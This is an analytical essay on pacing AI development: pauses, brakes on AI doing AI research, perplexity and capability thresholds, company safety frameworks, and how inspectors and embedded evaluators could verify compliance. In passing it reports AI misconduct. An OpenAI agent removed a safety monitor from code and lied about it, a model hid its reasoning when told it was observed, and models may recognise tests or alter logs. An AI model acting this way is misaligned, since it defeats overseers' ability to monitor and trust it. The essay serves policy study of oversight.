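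As r₁/r₀ grows, the delay approaches the full length of the wait. If a new model made progress ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would cause an 81-day delay. Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and says a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away. In that scenario, older models would soon fall far behind, and a wait would delay progress by nearly its full length. A 14-day wait would still give safety researchers only two weeks to study each model before it started work on the next.

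### Catching up after a pause

The delay a limit causes can also shrink after the limit ends. If a pause stops companies from training models but not from buying chips or thinking of better methods, they will accumulate unused chips and ideas. People call this an overhang, and it can make progress faster than normal once training resumes.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute proposed a six-month pause that covered only training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, or about 1.8-fold in six months. If the efficiency of methods kept tripling each year, it would grow about 1.7-fold over the same period. A company's first training run after the pause could then use about three times as much effective compute as the run it had postponed. The company could skip a step and recover much of the lost progress at once.

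The company would probably not recover all the lost progress, because it would have missed what it could have learned from the models in between and the help those models could have given its researchers. Davidson points out that retraining a model from scratch takes months, though a company with much better methods could accept a shorter run and still end up with a better model. Improvements to prompts, tools and fine-tuning often need no retraining, so those gains could arrive almost immediately.

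Investors pay for most of the chips because they expect better models, and they might fund fewer if they thought a pause would last for years. A six-week halt would hardly affect existing orders. A long pause may therefore create less overhang, relative to its length, than a short one.

The value of ideas stored up during a pause depends on whether there are enough chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that the better methods of recent years have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version they describe, better methods add nothing once they get ahead of the available computing. Suppose this is true and methods and computing are evenly matched when a one-year pause begins. If methods improve threefold but computing stays the same, the next model is no better than the last. If only computing grows, by 3.3-fold, capability on their measure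 also grows 3.3-fold, and if both grow, it increases almost tenfold.

The real world is less extreme, and they note that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs simply because companies were building larger and larger ones. During a long freeze on computing, researchers might look for methods that work well on small runs instead. Still, the example shows why it matters what a pause restricts. If it stops only training, ideas and chips continue to accumulate. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research into better methods and the manufacture of better AI chips, so it should leave a much smaller overhang, but its rules would be far more intrusive.

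A brake does not create the same overhang, because companies keep training larger models and putting new methods into them. A short waiting period might still leave a queue of work, since researchers could save their hardest problems for the new model and give it all of them when the wait ends. They would recover some of the lost time, though they would need chips for the experiments.

Research could speed up suddenly when a long brake ends. If a law banned AI from AI research for three years while companies kept improving their models with more computing power and human research, they would end up with models far better than any that had ever worked on a successor. Once the law expired, companies could put those models to work on research with no experience of how they behave in that role. A hard pause avoids this particular speed-up because nobody trains the better models. A government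 that wanted to end a long brake safely would have to let AI back into research gradually, starting with the older models.

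## Thresholds that would start and end a limit

Governments could also let development continue up to an agreed level of capability, then stop it until developers met a safety condition. Below that level, developers could train larger models and use AI in research freely. Once they reached it, the rule would have the same effect as a hard pause. This approach would suit someone who thinks today's models are tolerable but fears the next few.

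Such a rule can be stricter than it sounds, because a second threshold may follow the first. *We're not ready*, an earlier forum essay, describes a pause that ends once developers clearly know how to go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resumes before they go beyond that point. According to the essay, decades of pauses, or of small steps between pauses, might be right.

Thresholds are one way to pace AI development. Many people now support pacing but don't agree on what it involves. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as slowing down when faster progress would overwhelm institutions, but says nobody knows how to do this. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. To turn that definition into a rule, someone has to choose what to measure,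 at what level development would stop and what would allow it to resume.

### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". The Vanguard USA quotes the proposal from his essay "Perplexity and Intelligence". Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

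A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

**log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)**

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would score 0, and one that always gave it 50% would score about 0.69. The test has to use text the model did not see in training, since the model might otherwise have memorised the answers. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI uses data from its own internal code.

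| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A recent model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities, which nobody can yet name |

The percentages are converted from OpenAI's scores, assuming natural logarithms. The average gives extra weight to the model's worst guesses. Small differences add up because the model makes a new prediction at every token. Over 100 tokens, an improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text about three million times as probable.

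Pachocki prefers perplexity to task-specific tests because those tests soon become obsolete, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026). He also links falling perplexity to sudden gains in ability. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model that scored about 0.76, the model began answering long-standing questions one after another.

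He thinks the same could happen in AI research, with many fundamental advances in pretraining coming in quick succession "as soon as 2027". OpenAI's scores already improved much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, though AI played a meaningful part in designing its latest models.

The distance from 0.76 to 0.68 is the same as the distance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but the next step may matter more or less than that one did. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI does not know what the new abilities will be and may not be testing for them. A limit at 0.7 would be an obvious way to stop before that range, but he does not name a first limit or a date.

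His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Existing monitors are becoming less reliable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. In October, OpenAI said that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. Pachocki expects methods for auditing alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being tested.

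Developers would still have to agree how reliable the new monitor must be, and whether one company's success would end the limit for everyone or each company would need its own working monitor. Even with a clear milestone, they could reach the wrong conclusion if they judged it too early. In Finke's example, the AI system passed the paid test and then failed the public one.

Altman supports common limits. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he said the discussion could further the commitment to safety standards that companies made in September's White House Accord. But the day after the essay appeared, Infobae found no signed agreement and no public response from other laboratories.

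### What a perplexity limit would catch

A perplexity limit has an advantage over a FLOP limit because perplexity falls whether a company uses more chips or better methods. A FLOP limit becomes looser as training methods improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) described this weakening link between computing and capability. Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, so they could stop a training run when it reached the limit.

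Officials would also not need to know whether a person or an AI thought of the improvement. In a post that thezvi quotes, Boaz Barak of OpenAI describes the problem as a loop in which clever ideas lower perplexity and better models are better at having clever ideas. A perplexity limit would stop the loop at a chosen point without anyone having to decide which uses of AI in research to permit.

However, it would stop only the gains from pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. In OpenAI's own figures, as thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score despite being almost three years apart. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger, almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

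So if developers had agreed in 2023 to stop a little below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2, though the limit might have blocked GPT-4.5. A company that reached a perplexity limit today could also move its chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning. To prevent this, the rule would need a second limit on further training, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, or tests of what the finished model can do. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover either, but a full standard would have to specify the measurements.

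Pretraining has become important again since GPT-5.3, which makes his proposal more useful than it would have been a year earlier. GPT-6.2 is a large improvement over GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's next internal model is another large improvement over GPT-6.2. A limit on pretraining would now restrict a major source of progress, though not the only one.

### Comparing one company with another

Companies train and test their models on different data, so a company's score alone is weak evidence of how its model compares with a rival's. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. A model that uses longer tokens will have a worse score per token even if it predicts the same text equally well, because each token is harder to predict.

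Microsoft has shown that a fair comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, split into tokens in the same way. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that companies may in future need to report bits per byte, which measures prediction relative to the amount of text instead of the number of tokens. They would also need a shared test set. If that set became public, developers could train on it, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores meaningless.

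Anthropic has not published comparable figures. The company went public in November, and thezvi suggests that American securities law may make it difficult to publish them before the company's quiet period ends on 14 December. Cotra hopes other companies will follow OpenAI, and calls perplexity a natural measure for setting limits.

A lower perplexity also does not guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that a more confident model gets a lower perplexity only if its accuracy is also sufficiently higher. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, a model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 45% would guess wrong every time, yet its log-perplexity would be about 0.80. A model that gives the correct answer 99.9% on eight questions and 0.1% on the other two would be right 80% of the time, but its log-perplexity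 would be much worse, at 1.38, because confident mistakes raise perplexity so much.

Real frontier models are unlikely to differ this sharply, but a company could exploit the effect by making its model overconfident. This would worsen the model's score and keep it within the limit without changing any of its best guesses. Auditors would have to run the test themselves on the model the company actually uses.

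Because some text is impossible to predict perfectly, the scale also has a lowest score that no model can beat, and nobody knows what it is. Pachocki warns that progress will seem to slow near that score, even though small gains may then bring larger increases in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits would therefore not represent equal increases in danger.

Perplexity may not explain the jump in mathematics. Thezvi observes that many things about AI models improve at the same time, so perplexity may have fallen alongside the real cause. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. These doubts are a reason to treat 0.7 as a rough warning level, but the measure can still be useful because a limit can work without a perfect theory of why models become dangerous.

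### Amodei's thresholds and the evidence of safety

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei proposed a different kind of threshold as the fifth principle of his plan for legislation. The law would bar companies from training or deploying models that passed certain ability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted by Lifland. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* summarises this as a halt to development when models pass set thresholds, but the halt would apply only if safeguards had not kept up.

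For instance, a law might set a threshold for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company whose model crossed the threshold would have to show that it could prevent misuse and theft. It would matter little whether the model gained the ability in pretraining or in later reinforcement learning, so this threshold would avoid the main gap in a perplexity limit.

Much of the evidence would come from other parts of Amodei's plan. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model. Under Amodei's plan, a company with good enough safeguards might never have to stop, while under Pachocki's limits even a careful company would have to wait for the milestone.

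Amodei also sees less promise in capping the computing that companies use for AI R&D, which the AI Futures Project prefers. Such a cap would cover experiments and research agents as well as the final training run. His preference for thresholds fits his September essay, where he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but giving companies time to make models safe and outsiders time to confirm it. A threshold gives companies more reason to invest in safety than a cap does, because they can continue as soon as they have done that work, while a cap slows careful and careless companies alike.

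But a cap's strongest advantage is that it needs no proof of safety. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, examines a system in which a company must give outside auditors a convincing argument, known as a safety case, that its model will not cause harm or escape control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company has to halt development until it answers their concerns. Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

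*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety*, a forum essay, illustrates how much evidence a company might need. Even under some very optimistic assumptions, reducing existential risk to 0.25% would take evidence 13 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, this implies a starting risk of about 3%.

Passing one test may provide far less than that. Suppose a safe model always passes, while a dangerous one passes only when it recognises the test, which happens half the time. The safe model is only twice as likely to pass. Passing four independent tests would give a ratio of 16 to 1, enough to meet the standard. But tests of the same model are rarely independent, because a model that recognises one may well recognise the others.

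Amodei's thresholds need a rule for what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Requiring the company to prove safety could turn a threshold into a long pause, but if the government must prove danger, companies could pass almost any threshold while experts argued. Neither rule applied when OpenAI released Astra. According to Rodriguez, the company released the model even though the testers had told it they could not tell whether the model was safe.

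Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable, given how little anyone knows about assessing these risks. With a clear burden of proof, everyone would at least know what to do when experts disagreed, though the science would remain unsettled.

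Westover also thinks a threshold would slow development too late. A company might find that it could not stop as quickly as it expected, and thieves could steal its research methods even if it never built a dangerous model. Amodei could address the first problem by setting thresholds well below the dangerous level, but he would need to know roughly where that level is, and OpenAI says it does not know this for the abilities it expects next. The risk of theft is a reason to require strong security before any threshold is reached, since blocking a model does not protect the research methods behind it.

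Amodei also has the harder measurement problem. Thezvi complains that Anthropic prefers capability tests to perplexity but has not named a concrete alternative. A cap on the rate of progress may not avoid this problem. Barak thinks one is necessary but does not know a good way to set it, according to thezvi in *Being Against Handoverism*.

### The companies' thresholds for self-improvement

Companies already have their own thresholds, including some for AI that speeds up AI research. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company policies generally call for stronger protection against model theft and more safeguards on deployment when a model approaches a threshold. Development can continue under most of these requirements.

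The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, sets a "Critical" level for self-improvement, which *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes and criticises. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and the company sustains that speed for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that speed.

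At that point, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard. This is close to a hard pause within one company, with no fixed end. Its exit condition is weaker than Pachocki's because OpenAI would decide for itself what the safeguards must achieve.

Anthropic's threshold is lower, at a twofold acceleration, according to the same critique. In the 2025 version of its policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, Anthropic explained that reaching a capability threshold meant it had to upgrade its protections. It had to halt development only if it could not provide those protections in time. Under that version, Anthropic also treated a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

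Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing of 26 October 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The warning deserves attention because, as Tech Trenches notes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But companies list many possible problems in such filings, and by writing "may", Anthropic committed itself to very little. According to thezvi, Anthropic also said in the filing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

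When Anthropic later said that it had met the threshold, it continued its research on more capable models. A voluntary 14-day wait followed, but the response was still much milder than the halt OpenAI's policy requires at the Critical level. OpenAI requires that halt only after a much larger acceleration.

### Whether the alarms come too late

The main criticism of OpenAI's threshold is that most of the danger could arrive before it applies. If "several months" means six, a company working at five times the 2024 speed would make two and a half years of progress before it had to stop. The critique puts the figure at roughly three years. If each generation took four weeks, OpenAI could go through about six generations in those six months, as many as Häggström allows between the take-off of RSI and the loss of control.

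OpenAI could stop sooner if a model became a superhuman research scientist first. According to the critique, this would also be too late, because the model would already surpass the best human researchers. The framework also provides no test for when a model has reached that level. OpenAI could choose to halt earlier, but the threshold would not require it.

A lower threshold gives more warning. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, treats AI that triples the pace of software progress as very dangerous. Software progress here means improvement in everything except computing power. If better methods had been halving the computing power needed for training every year, tripling that pace would halve it every four months, cutting it to an eighth in one year.

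Forethought therefore recommends a pause at a twofold acceleration, unless the company already has strong protections. The basic trigger is a company making three years of normal software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. If AI is very likely to be the cause, one year of progress in six months is enough. Companies would measure their progress every two months. They would also test whether new models can do research tasks on their own, in case progress accelerates too suddenly for the two-monthly measurements to catch it.

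By this standard, Anthropic may already have passed the warning threshold and be close to the danger threshold. METR found that the overall pace of improvement in the company's models had about doubled. On Cotra's assumptions, that requires software to improve about three times as fast. The comparison is rough, because Forethought measures against the pace of 2020 to 2023, METR used a later baseline, and AI did not cause all of the acceleration. Still, software progress can speed up more than overall progress does, so a company that waits for the overall figure to reach a threshold may act late.

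Forethought's protections would require a company to have security that could keep a well-resourced government from stealing its models, and enough control over its AI to prevent it from corrupting later models. An outside organisation would also have to approve major decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. If Anthropic did not have all of these protections, Forethought's rule would probably have required it to pause during 2026.

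The disadvantage of an early threshold is that nobody can measure a small acceleration precisely. METR's range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be well below or well above a twofold threshold. The critique of OpenAI's policy makes a similar point about Epoch AI's estimate of how fast pretraining becomes more efficient, which has an upper bound about three times its lower bound. A fivefold acceleration would be easier to recognise, but by then the company might have little time to respond.

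Forethought sensibly proposes that if progress is fast enough but the cause is unclear, the company should pause temporarily while it investigates. Some of these pauses would be unnecessary. Anyone who expects the acceleration to compound quickly should accept that, while someone who expects it to fade will want stronger evidence before pausing.

The critique instead proposes a halt once AI can succeed half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two months, about as long as a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An independent body would measure this. The threshold is more concrete than "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but METR or another evaluator would first need a large set of two-month tasks with reliable answers, and such tasks are slow and expensive to build.

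### Who decides that a company has crossed the line

Companies have an incentive to find that they are still below a threshold. According to the critique, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. OpenAI alone would therefore have decided whether it had to halt its own business.

METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, which suggests that this is a practical problem and that outsiders with access to internal data can correct a company's account.

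Outside review would help only if it had consequences. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its real decisions. An evaluator who can declare a threshold crossed and start the halt would be harder to evade than one who can only comment on a report.

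OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Because the halt ends when the safeguards meet the required standard, a lower standard could end it sooner.

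Forethought allows a similar exception to its proposed speed limit, for a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival. Without the exception, a careful company that stops may leave careless ones to build the most advanced AI. But when AI is advancing fast enough to cross these thresholds, several companies are likely to be close together, and each could use the exception because of what another had done, so the halt would be weakest when it was most needed.

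## Who must take part, and how compliance could be checked

A company would have less reason to use such an exception if it could check that its rivals had stopped. For a hard pause, some of the evidence is visible from outside, because a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips in a large building that uses a lot of electricity. To check a brake on RSI, an inspector has to find out which model did which research, and almost all the records that would show this are inside the company.

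### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues build the checks in their draft treaty around AI chips. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, bring it into a declared facility and register the chips, with serial numbers where possible. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed.

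Other governments could compare the register with their own intelligence. A data centre with more than 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent, is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Intelligence services can probably find one with about 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be very difficult. Each government would have to look for small clusters within its own borders, using sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians and police investigations.

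This would not help if the government itself were hiding the chips, so the treaty also relies on spying, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one country demands to see a site it finds suspicious.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty. It already admits international nuclear inspectors without belonging to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement. China's emerging chip industry would also need monitoring.

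*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, so today's chips will soon be a small part of the total. Scher and colleagues would still locate today's chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's supply.

### Checking what the chips do

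Under a hard pause, companies could keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish this from training new ones. They could measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic from outside, but these give only clues. Inside, they could install tamper-proof cameras, require the operator to declare each job, and rerun some of the jobs to check the declarations.

They could also make large training runs impractical by requiring slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so slow cables would let a company serve its customers but not train a successor model. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

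Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that can securely report their own use, though adapting existing chips might take only one or two. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access. This has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

Anthropic is more pessimistic, and wrote in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". This is compatible with Scher and colleagues' view that large data centres are hard to hide, because a satellite can find the building but can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers. Anthropic cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent for verification. Under that treaty, inspectors outside a former missile factory could weigh or sometimes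 X-ray the trucks that left it. Such checks would not detect a trained model, because it is a file.

The treaty's ban on some research is harder to check than its limits on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, because a new method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

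### What an inspector would need to enforce a brake

Limits on chips do little to enforce a brake, because an AI agent doing research is an existing model running on chips, just like a chatbot answering a customer. Slow cables between chips that prevent a large training run would not stop the agent from writing code for one.

Suppose a company must keep its new Model B out of capability research for 90 days. On day 20, an inspector could use several kinds of evidence to check whether the company has complied so far.

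| Evidence | What it could establish | Where it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access permissions | Which projects Model B could work on | Inside | Staff could carry its answers into another project |
| Usage logs | Which model handled each request | Inside | A person or an agent could alter them |
| Compute accounts | How much computing each model and team used | Inside, and partly with cloud providers | They show the amount of work, not its purpose |
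| Interviews | How researchers reached a result | Inside, or with former staff | Staff may not know, or may fear for their jobs |
| Whistleblowers | Violations the company hides | Inside until someone speaks out | Nobody may come forward |
| Power use and chip counts | How much computing a site can do | Outside | They look the same whichever model is running |

Permissions are the best place to start, because the inspector can compare a short list of approved projects with the company's system settings. She would then need logs to check that the settings had worked. Compute accounts could reveal a gap, for example if Model B had used far more computing than the approved safety projects would require.

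The logs need protection from the models as well as from the staff. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record it as critical to security. That month, a METR staff member and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring the company's agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR researcher had also found several at Anthropic in March. An inspector who relied on such a system without testing it could miss a violation.

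Inspectors could also use Scher and colleagues' idea of rerunning declared jobs. If a log records that Model A wrote a piece of code, the inspector could give Model A the same request and see whether it produces something similar. Models vary their answers, so this would be weak evidence unless the company had also saved the settings needed to repeat the original answer exactly. For larger questions, the inspector could interview researchers. If none of them can explain where an important idea came from, the inspector has a reason to look at the agents' logs.

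A waiting period is probably easier to check than other brakes because checking it requires no judgement about human control. Inspectors could also compare the dates of the risk assessments in Amodei's plan with the logs.

Even a company's own pause is hard to check without this kind of access. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed pretraining run or will see the run start. A ban on large training runs avoids part of this problem, because inspectors only have to establish that no such run is under way, not when the company would otherwise have started it.

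### What embedded evaluators have received

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They could see most of the evidence that a brake requires. Dario Amodei wants them because Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

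In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It also encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may say what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the removal.

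METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic also has a middle tier, whose members receive less information but can publish without permission. A lower tier is for narrow reviews that the company must approve before publication.

It is too early to tell how narrow the redactions will be in practice. Redactions removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration, although the study began in August, before Anthropic announced these terms.

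Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements in detail.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | First task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; limits on publishing what employees tell them |
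| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce | Examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Thezvi welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but says the access is "nothing like employee level". The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of their four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so none would show whether it had kept a new model out of research for a required number of days.

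Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. OpenAI apparently dismissed the three over how they shared information with an outside safety project. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about what they tell an evaluator, which would weaken interviews as a source of evidence.

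OpenAI says its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality. The concern is legitimate, because evaluators can be attacked too. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public AI models, though it believes the attackers saw no sensitive information. The need for secrecy would justify restricted laptops and supervised rooms, but it doesn't explain why no evaluator has the job of checking OpenAI's compliance.

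The evaluators' independence is another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies also run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. An agency that enforced a brake could pay the evaluators itself, perhaps with a fee from the companies, so that an evaluator would not lose a client by writing a harsh report.

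The number of auditors also matters. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about a full audit, but checking a waiting period is a much smaller job. Six people might manage it if the company automatically recorded every use of the new model.

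### What Anthropic said a slowdown would require

Evaluators at one company cannot determine what its rivals are doing. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown or pause would need several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

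Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other frontier developers did so verifiably. It said this would be hard to arrange because any company that secretly continued could take the lead, and because the trust and inspection systems behind earlier arms-control agreements took decades to build. A single company could pause immediately, but in Anthropic's view this would mostly change which company is in front.

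People disagreed about whether Anthropic had called for a pause. Goldstein writes that it urged its rivals to build a system of AI arms control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes Anthropic's essay as a "call for a pause", but also quotes Anthropic asking only for the option to pause. Jack Clark, the essay's co-author, told CNN that Anthropic would keep building. He compared the company's position to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

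The essay's wording supports the narrower reading, that in June Anthropic wanted the world to be able to pause but was not asking anyone to stop. It promised research and meetings to help make a pause possible. Amodei's later rejection of a pause is therefore less of a reversal than it seems, although he now calls pausing undesirable as well as infeasible.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's essay was a genuine call to slow down. He gave a slowdown "zero chance" and said that, even leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never agree to one. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's conditional promise "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. Sceptics also distrusted the timing, because the essay appeared days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public.

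The critics are right that the promise did not require Anthropic to give anything up in June. But the conditions are useful whatever the company's motives, because they describe what an inspection system would have to achieve. They are also demanding, because any frontier developer that refused to join could block the arrangement unless its government forced it to take part.

Goldstein thinks Anthropic understated the difficulty of a pause. It would need the cooperation of chip designers and manufacturers, and of China, which the essay never mentions by name. He doubts that China would join and thinks it has shown interest in safeguards largely to weaken the American advantage.

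### How much of the American lead each measure would use

If China did not join, a limit on American companies would give Chinese companies time to catch up. Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at about six to seven months, close to Finke's estimate of seven months.

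The table compares Amodei's range with the delays calculated earlier for a complete halt and for a single waiting period, assuming that every American frontier company stops or waits while Chinese companies continue at full speed.

| Measure | Progress lost | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt for 42 days | 42 days | 23% | 12% |
| 90-day wait, new model makes progress 20% faster | 15 days | 8% | 4% |
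| 90-day wait, new model doubles progress | 45 days | 25% | 12% |
| 90-day wait, no progress without the new model | 90 days | 49% | 25% |

Anthropic's delay of at least 42 days slows it less than a complete halt would, because small-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). But if companies produced four significantly better models a year, each of which sped up progress by 20%, a 90-day wait for each model would set them back about 60 days a year. They would then lose a six-month lead in about three years if Chinese companies kept their pace.

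Chinese companies might not keep their pace, because part of their speed comes from following American companies. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese companies can train on American models' answers, adopt methods American companies have already proved, and learn from published research. Spies can also steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

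Chinese companies' reliance on following American ones matters most for a long pause. If only American companies stopped, Chinese ones could still learn from the models already on sale, and Scher and colleagues expect the nearest to catch up after about six months. It would then have nobody to follow. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further after catching up. That seems plausible, but Chinese companies would still make progress, though more slowly, and would probably move ahead if the American pause lasted for years.

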